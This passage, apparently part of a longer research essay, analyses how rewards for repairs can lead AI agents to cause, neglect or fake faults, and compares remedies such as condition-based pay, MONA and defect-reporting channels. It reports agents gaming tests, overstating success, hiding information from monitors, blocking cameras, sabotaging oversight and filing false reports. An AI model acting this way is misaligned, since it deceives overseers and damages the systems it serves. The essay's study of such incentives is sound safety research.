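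These penalties cover only what the designers recognise as harmful. Deleting a database is easy to put on a list of forbidden operations, but restarting a program is an ordinary repair that is necessary in some situations and not in others. Penalties can also miss behaviour that nobody sees. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, at first to pass messages to each other. OpenAI noticed only after this caused a crash in early July. It then removed the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. The outage was apparently a by-product of cheating, not an attempt to earn a reward for ending it.

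Højmark and colleagues' results support both sides. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a model that pays close attention to its grader might also avoid causing outages if it expects a penalty for them. But it might behave differently wherever it thought the penalty did not apply, for example with a customer who looks only at recovery times.

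Customers could detect the problem by tracking how many incidents occur as well as how long they take to resolve. Amazon Ads did both, and reported that its number of incidents remained stable while the agent helped to resolve them faster. But the data come from April and May 2026, before AWS let the agent make changes through directed actions. The agent mainly investigated incidents, so the stable count shows little about what would happen if it could also restart and reconfigure systems. The Amazon team has since begun trying other agents that use the first agent's findings to release fixes autonomously. An incident count from that trial would be much more informative, although the team would still need to account for changes in its software and traffic.

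### From training to real use

A trick learned in one training environment may not work anywhere else. An agent that has learned to edit a particular test file, for example, cannot use that trick at a company that does not have the file. A habit of causing crises would carry over only if it were general enough to fit a new system with different alarms and repairs.

There is evidence that cheating can generalise. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on programming problems, where it learned to pass by altering the files that tested its work. They then implanted opposite beliefs about whether the grader liked a certain style of code, unrelated to altering files. This shifted the share of answers in that style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. In another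 model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew much less, from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more readily.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, examined whether learning to game rewards leads a model to misbehave in other ways. Rogero reports that models that learned reward hacking became far more likely to deceive, to disrupt the systems monitoring them and to sabotage AI safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. That matters for repair agents, whose work is much more like a complex task than a chat. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the other misbehaviour became less common, which suggests that reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour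 partly because the model treats the hacking as forbidden.

The Anthropic study suggests that a model which has learned to cheat on programming tests might sabotage a system for reasons unrelated to any later reward for repairing it. That would be dangerous, but it would not confirm that rewards for handling crises lead AI systems to cause them, because changing the reward for repairs would not stop the sabotage. To test for that effect, an investigator would have to compare the same model under different rewards for repairs.

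Some evidence also comes from ordinary use of AI programming agents. Rogero cites an analysis of real sessions by Transluce, a research organisation. The analysts found high rates of agents overstating success and weakening checks on their work, with severe examples in nearly 2 percent of sessions. These behaviours are closer to faking a repair than to causing an outage, but they show that agents also cheat outside tests.

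Selection by customers happens in real use, so it doesn't require a habit to carry over from training. If one version of an agent keeps customers by producing impressive recovery figures, it spreads even if nothing in its training resembled the customers' systems.

### An outage agent scored on recovery time

Suppose a company trains an agent to deal with outages and scores it on its average recovery time, with lower being better. In the first stage of training, software breaks one service, and the agent is timed until the service recovers. The agent has no incentive to cause outages at this stage, because the only outage that counts began before it did anything, and a second would only distract it.

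In the second stage, the agent maintains a simulated company's services in eight-hour shifts. Four faults occur during each shift, and the agent takes an average of 30 minutes to fix each one. Repair time starts when an alarm reports that a service is down, regardless of who caused the outage. In Microsoft's example of a proposed repair, restarting a service may interrupt it for 30 to 60 seconds. An agent that restarts a healthy service can therefore cause an outage that ends by itself within about a minute.

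| Behaviour during one shift | Outages counted | Total downtime (minutes) | Average recovery (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the four faults | 4 | 120 | 30 |
| Also restarts one healthy service | 5 | 121 | 24.2 |
| Also restarts four healthy services | 8 | 124 | 15.5 |

The incentive appears here because the score is an average, like the downtime penalty that rewarded a supplier for extra failures. Any outage the agent can end faster than its current average improves the score. The company could ignore interruptions shorter than five minutes, but a five-minute outage would still bring the average down to 25. The agent can usually reverse an outage it caused quickly because it knows what it did, whereas it may take a long time to diagnose natural faults. Agents that are bad at repairing natural faults therefore have the most to gain. In Tian and colleagues' test, the best of ten methods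 scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents hardly ever completed a repair while the fault was still active.

The incentive would disappear if the company scored the agent on total downtime, or if the software counted only the faults it had injected. Both changes are easy in a simulation, but once the agent started work on real systems, the company would need a different way to identify outages the agent had caused.

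Next, the agent has to try the strategy during training. Repair agents restart programs all the time, so they are much more likely to restart one needlessly by accident than to sabotage one deliberately. Suppose a needless restart happens in one shift out of 50, and the company trains the agent on 10,000 shifts. The average in each of the 200 affected shifts is about 5.8 minutes better than it would otherwise have been. If other differences between shifts typically move the average by 10 minutes in either direction, they add an error of only about 0.7 minutes to a comparison based on 200 shifts. The 5.8-minute advantage would be clear enough for training to strengthen the habit. If the accident happened only once in 10,000 shifts, random variation would hide its advantage, and the incentive would exist but have no effect.

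A penalty could stop the habit from forming. Penalizing the agent for every restart would remove the gain, but would also discourage restarts that are needed. The company could instead penalize only needless restarts, if the simulator can identify which services were healthy. A penalty that covered only dangerous operations such as deletions would leave the incentive in place, because a restart would not trigger it.

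The company then puts the agent to work. If an engineer has to approve each change, the agent needs a reason for the restart, and a report that a service is running slowly may be enough. Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of action they consistently approve. Quick restarts that seem harmless are likely to be among them. After the switch, the engineer would no longer see the proposals in advance, although the agent would still report what it had done.

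The company might still notice. With four natural outages per shift and about 90 shifts in a month, it would expect around 360 outages. One needless restart per shift would raise that to 450. If outages occur at random, the monthly total would usually vary by only about 19 either way, so an increase of 90 would be obvious to anyone who looked. Finding the cause would be harder, since a rise in short interruptions could also come from new customers, a rushed software release or a more sensitive alarm.

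## Ways to reward solutions without rewarding causes

Scoring the outage agent on total downtime would reward it for the system's condition. Researchers who train agents to defend simulated computer networks have compared several rewards of this kind.

### Rewarding a clean network

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested five reward designs in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. In the simpler of their two simulators, the network is a line of 2 to 50 computers. An attacker enters at one fixed computer and tries to spread, attacking on about 90% of steps. The defending agent can scan the network, restore a computer, or place a decoy to delay the attacker. Each episode lasts 100 steps. The other simulator imitates a company network with 13 machines in three sections, where the attacker tries to reach a server that runs the company's operations.

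For each design and network, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from scratch and tested them over 1,000 episodes. They counted the computers under the attacker's control at each step, so lower is better. They adapted the same rewards for the company network.

| Reward at each step | Line networks, all sizes | Line of 50 computers | Company network |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 6.58 | 1.35 |
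| +1 if no computer is compromised | 2.69 | 9.75 | 1.29 |
| −1 for each compromised computer, plus charges for the agent's actions | 6.21 | 16.06 | 1.41 |
| −1 for each compromised computer | 6.29 | 17.78 | Not tested |
| −1 only if all computers are compromised | 10.29 | 26.76 | 2.77 |

Agents did best when they earned reward for keeping the whole network clean. On the line of 50 computers, when the attacker always moved before the defender, all 50 agents trained with the top two designs found the best possible defence, and none of the 75 trained with the other three did. Bates and colleagues think that detailed rewards hold agents back by setting arbitrary relative values for unlike things, such as a compromised laptop and the trouble of restoring it. The reward that penalised only total defeat failed because an agent that defends even moderately well seldom loses every computer, so it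 seldom gets a penalty to learn from.

The advantage was much smaller on the company network, and some results there favour the standard reward. Agents rewarded only for a clean network let the attacker disrupt the key server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. In the worst 5 percent of cases they had about 3.1 compromised machines, compared with 2.0. A company that cared mainly about that one server might reasonably choose the standard reward.

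*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes that standard reward. Each turn, the defender loses 0.1 for every ordinary machine that the attacker fully controls and 1 for every server. It loses 10 if the attacker disrupts the key server, and 1 whenever it restores a machine. Penalising restoration is the opposite of rewarding each fix, and it can encourage neglect. Restoring an ordinary machine brings a penalty of 1 and prevents a loss of 0.1 a turn, so the defender needs ten turns to break even unless the attacker would otherwise have spread. Near the end of an episode, the agent may do better to leave the intruder alone. The agents that Bates and colleagues rewarded only for a clean network had no restoration penalty, yet they restored machines more sparingly.

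None of the five designs rewarded the agent for each intruder it removed, so the experiment does not show how that reward would have affected its behaviour. The agents had no way to let an attacker in, but they could have neglected their defences. When the defender moves first, well-placed decoys can keep the network completely clean, and on the line of 50 computers 23 of the 25 agents rewarded only for a clean network learned to do this. An agent given a reward of 1 for each removal would get nothing for that perfect defence, but nearly 90 per episode if it placed no decoys and restored a computer after every attack. Adding this reward as a sixth design would test whether agents learn to neglect their defences.

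Bates and colleagues also found that such simulators usually check the network only at the end of each step, so the score leaves out any computer that an attacker takes over and the defender restores within the step. Bates and colleagues instead counted the highest number of compromised computers at any point in the step. Payment for condition has the same weakness when the payer checks at known times, because an agent can let a problem occur between checks and still collect full pay.

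### Paying for flying hours

An airline can easily check how many hours an engine has flown, which makes engines a good candidate for payment for condition. But the gain of 25 to 40 percent in the Rolls-Royce comparison depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. A 2009 draft by Guajardo and colleagues covers 763 engines from 62 customers. On average, engines under repair contracts flew 3,712 hours between removals for maintenance, about a tenth more than the 3,369 hours flown by engines under hourly contracts. Hourly contracts did better only after the researchers adjusted for larger airlines and owners of certain engine models being more likely to choose them. The draft put the gain at 10 to 25 percent, below the published figure, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

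The draft also describes how hourly contracts could improve the figures without making engines better overall. A supplier that earns nothing while an hourly customer's engine is on the ground may serve that customer first, so some of the gap between the two types of contract could come from worse service for airlines that pay per repair.

Suppliers can also improve their results by choosing easier work. Guajardo and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Shen, which found that performance-based contracts led non-profit providers of addiction treatment to select less severe patients. An engineer whose pay depended on boilers working would prefer new boilers. The payer could set a higher rate for old ones, but would need to know how often old boilers normally fail.

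### The robot that closes its eyes

A company defending a real computer network cannot look up whether the network is clean, so it would have to base an agent's reward on what its monitoring detects. The agent could then gain by detecting less. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 25 specialists, who recommended simple rewards tied closely to the goal. They warned that simulators often give an agent information that no real defender would have, such as a list of compromised machines. Hicks and Bates also ran the network experiment, so the advice is not independent support for it.

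An office cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes could close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues add that it might cover messes with something it cannot see through, or hide from people so nobody can tell it about new ones.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each minute in which it sees no mess. In an eight-hour shift there are 20 messes, and each takes three minutes to find and clean. A robot that cleans them all earns 420, and one that keeps its eyes closed earns 480. If the robot instead earned 1 only for each minute in which it had recently looked at the whole floor and found it clean, closing its eyes would earn nothing. Covering the messes with rugs would still earn almost 480, so someone would also have to check under the rugs.

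*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this as tampering with the information a reward function receives. In its example, an agent earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area, but it can also add fake diamonds to its own view, as if taping small pictures to its camera lens. It collects the most reward by filling the view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

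An agent has less reason to block the camera that determines its reward if it needs the same camera for its work. A robot that covers the camera it navigates with can no longer find its way around. If a separate camera determines the reward, the robot can cover that camera and lose nothing. An independent inspection camera is therefore an improvement only if the robot cannot reach it.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss Bill Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. A robot that has seen a coffee stain gains nothing by closing its eyes, because it still has a record of the stain. To deal with messes the robot has never seen, the designers can withhold the reward until the robot has good grounds for believing that the floor is clean. This approach requires the designers to read the robot's beliefs correctly, because the robot can earn reward by getting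 into a belief state that they misread.

### Cutting the path from cause to reward

Instead of paying for condition, a payer can keep rewarding repairs but prevent that reward from encouraging the agent to cause problems. Everitt and colleagues show how to find the link between an act and a reward with a causal influence diagram. Squares represent an agent's decisions, circles represent other events, diamonds represent rewards, and arrows show what affects what. For the heating engineer, the arrows run from loosening a fitting to a leak, from the leak to a repair, and from the repair to a fee.

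An agent has reason to cause an event for the sake of reward only if it can influence the event and the event raises the reward. In a causal diagram, the event must lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If no such path exists, the agent has no reason to influence the event. A path doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive, though, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

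With a fixed wage, the engineer's fee would no longer depend on the repair, but the engineer would have no financial reason to repair anything. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a more selective approach. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10.

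Farquhar, Carey and Everitt instead calculate the agent's reward for each action as if the person had stayed on the path. Pushing the person in then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent sees that the short way is open and takes it.

This is nearly what a payer wants from a repairer. The payer would calculate the engineer's reward as if each fitting had aged naturally, so the engineer would still earn the fee for mending a natural leak but nothing extra for loosening a fitting. The ceiling on waste-gas credits works similarly, since it is based on what each factory produced before it knew of the scheme.

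Tightening a loose fitting also changes its condition, so this method would pay the engineer nothing for prevention either. Prevention and neglect would then pay the same. The payer also has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Over several steps, experiments alone generally cannot measure this, so the designers need a good simulator or further assumptions.

An agent with no incentive to cause a problem can still cause it by accident. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried their method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had used, it slowed the shift in readers' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy. But tastes shifted even when the recommendations were completely random. Likewise, a repair agent with no reason to break a service might still break it by restarting it clumsily.

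### Judging one step at a time

An agent also can't learn to cause problems unless its training connects an early action with a later reward. In the boiler model, an agent that gives no weight to the future never gains from sabotage. But it also never does maintenance, because maintenance lowers its reward now and raises it later.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to keep maintenance worthwhile. It replaces later rewards with an overseer's judgement, made at the time, of how useful an action will be. Suppose an overseer gives an engineer 3 for tightening a worn valve, 10 for mending a leak and 0 for loosening a fitting. When deciding whether to loosen the fitting, the engineer doesn't count the 10 for later mending the resulting leak. Tightening the valve earns 3 at once, although its benefit lies months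 ahead.

One experiment with MONA comes close to rewarding an agent for solving a problem it sets itself. A language model first wrote tests for a programming task, then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they covered little, and then for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones. Ten training runs of each method showed this pattern. Both methods used the same rewards, and the overseer did not have to notice the cheating.

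In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality fully predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey nationality through its choice of words. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

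In a third test, an agent on a simple grid earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so they could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The overseer must judge whether an action seems sensible before seeing how it turns out. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval was based on giving the rewritten text to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and scoring the copy's decision. The cheating returned because the model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. A company that approved repairs by checking whether they later improved the outage figures would have the same problem.

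MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. For example, a repair agent could falsely report that a healthy service was running slowly and get approval to restart it. MONA also won't find good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, which they thought monitoring could handle, and suggested it for more capable ones.

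Learning the overseer's approval may also be difficult. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats the grid experiment with five ways of producing the approval. In its short training runs, agents with learned approval performed worse than they could have. Longer training might restore their performance or bring the cheating back. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that choosing between versions of an agent by their long-run results can also reintroduce an incentive that one-step training hides.

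### Finding out who caused it

Penalizing an agent for causing problems requires someone to establish the cause, and that person should gain nothing from the answer. The suspect should also have no control over the evidence, as with the GPS data in Ragusa. A company should therefore keep its outage logs where the repair agent cannot edit them. With software, a company can sometimes avoid assigning blame by checking an agent's findings in a fresh copy of the system, as in the test of the flaw-hunting agent.

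Investigators will sometimes blame the wrong person, and this limits how large a penalty can be. Suppose a responder earns *R* for a repair, and investigators blame a guilty responder with probability *q* and an innocent one with probability *f*. Ignoring effort and delay, a penalty of *R*/*q* is enough to cancel the gain from sabotage. An honest responder then expects to keep

*R* − *f*(*R*/*q*) = *R*(1 − *f*/*q*)

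If investigators catch half of all saboteurs and wrongly blame one innocent responder in 20, it takes a penalty of 20 to cancel a saboteur's expected profit from a fee of 10, and an honest responder keeps 9 on average. If they catch only a tenth of saboteurs, the penalty rises to 100 and the honest responder keeps 5. If they blame the guilty and the innocent equally often, the honest responder keeps nothing. Harsher penalties can therefore make up for weak detection only by reducing what honest responders earn.

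Although the average loss is 5, one in 20 honest responders would lose 100 for attending an emergency, so some might stop volunteering or wait for a colleague to arrive first. Those who answer the most calls would face the most accusations.

A heavy penalty also discourages people from admitting accidents. An engineer who breaks a service by mistake could repair it quietly and be thanked instead of reporting it and being punished. The payer could withhold the fee from people who repair their own mistakes and penalize only deliberate damage. An engineer who confessed would still lose the fee, but that is a small loss, and colleagues would find out what went wrong. Intent is harder to prove than cause, though, so some saboteurs would lose only the fee.

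Even good investigations do little about neglect, and it is hard to show that vigilance reduces sabotage, as South Carolina's programme illustrates.

### Separating running from repair

Another remedy is to reduce the opportunity to cause problems. A company can have one team run its systems and another repair them, and give the repair team access only when something breaks. In the boiler model, the agent would have no access to a working boiler and so could not sabotage it.

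However, a repairer who has the boiler open can loosen another fitting or choose a repair that won't last long. The company would have to inspect repairs and pay nothing if the fault soon returns. The repairers also learn which seals wear out first, but can no longer replace them in advance. And the team that runs the system may become careless if someone else pays for repairs. Charging that team for repairs would encourage prevention, but also give it a reason to hide faults.

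Division of labour offers less protection if the two parties cooperate. A guard and an accomplice could stage a discovery that neither could manage alone. With AI systems, one may be able to defeat the division without the other's cooperation. In the loan experiment with the fixed copy, only one of the two models was learning, and it still found a way to pass on forbidden information. If a company used one agent to review code and another to repair outages, but scored the reviewer on the repairer's results, the reviewer could learn to let through the faults that the repairer fixed fastest. Each agent therefore needs its own score. Using two different models would also help, because copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses.

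### A channel for reporting defects

An agent that notices a fault may neglect it or fake a solution because it has no good alternative. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether AI programming agents cheat less when they can report a defect to a human reviewer. The agents worked on nine programming problems with faulty automatic checks, some of which rejected valid answers. Writing expected answers into the program or altering the test files counted as cheating.

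Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, making 360 attempts per condition.

| What the agent received | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A reporting channel | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| The policy and the channel | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the channel, six of the eight models stopped cheating. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models, one of which cheated slightly more often with the channel alone than with neither measure. The share of problems solved hardly changed, so the agents were not just using reports as an excuse to give up. The channel came with advice that reporting is always better than gaming the tests, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that advice.

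Of the agents' 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the defect. Gomez also had another model read the agents' visible reasoning for signs that they had noticed a problem. This caught the defect in 38.2 percent of the attempts where a channel was available, and adding the reports raised the figure to 48.3 percent.

That accuracy does not show whether a reporting channel leads to false reports, because Gomez never offered it on a problem without a defect. Nine sound problems served as a comparison, but only under ordinary instructions. Even a low rate of false reports on sound tasks could produce more false reports than genuine ones. If one task in 100 has a defect and agents report about a fifth of the defects, as they did here, they would file about 21 genuine reports in 10,000 tasks. If they also filed a report on just 1 percent of the sound tasks, there would be 99 false ones.

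The agents also gained nothing from reporting. Gomez notes that after agents facing impossible tasks in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Rewarding each report of a broken task would be like paying people per fix, because an agent might report imaginary defects, or break a task and report that. Reviewers could guard against both by confirming each defect in an untouched copy of the task before giving a reward.

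Competition gives agents another reason to lie. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate rivals. A company that let repair agents report each other's mistakes would therefore need to check the accusations, as it would with human staff.

### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy leaves some problems unsolved, so a payer may need to combine them. For example, paying an agent to keep something in good condition rewards prevention but also tempts the agent to hide faults. Inspections that the agent cannot influence would reduce that temptation.

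| Remedy | Causing | Neglect | Faking | New failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for condition | Removes the gain | Rewards prevention if the pay exceeds its cost | Invented faults earn nothing, but hiding real ones pays | Not looking, or choosing easy cases |
| Potential-based rewards | Remove the gain | Remove the gain, but do not reward prevention | Remove the gain if the charge also applies to invented faults | Penalties for bad luck when repairs are slow |
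| Calculating reward as if the agent had not affected the fault | Removes the gain | Removes the gain, but does not reward prevention | Little effect | Errors in estimating what would have happened |
| MONA | Removes the gain from later repairs | Can reward prevention that the overseer recognises as useful | Fails if a single step can fool the overseer | Misleading the overseer |
| Tracing causes and penalising them | Deters if investigators are accurate | Weak, because neglect leaves few traces | Deters if someone checks the work | Fear of responding or of admitting accidents |
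| Separating running from repair | Reduces the opportunity | Protects time for prevention, but short-lived repairs can still pay | Little effect | Collusion and lost knowledge |
| Channel for reporting defects | Little effect | Gives an agent that notices a fault another option | Reduced cheating in tests, especially with a policy | False reports, or defects made in order to report them |
| Checking findings in a fresh copy | Removes credit for planted faults | No effect | Removes credit for faked findings | Reliance on a copy that may differ from the real system |
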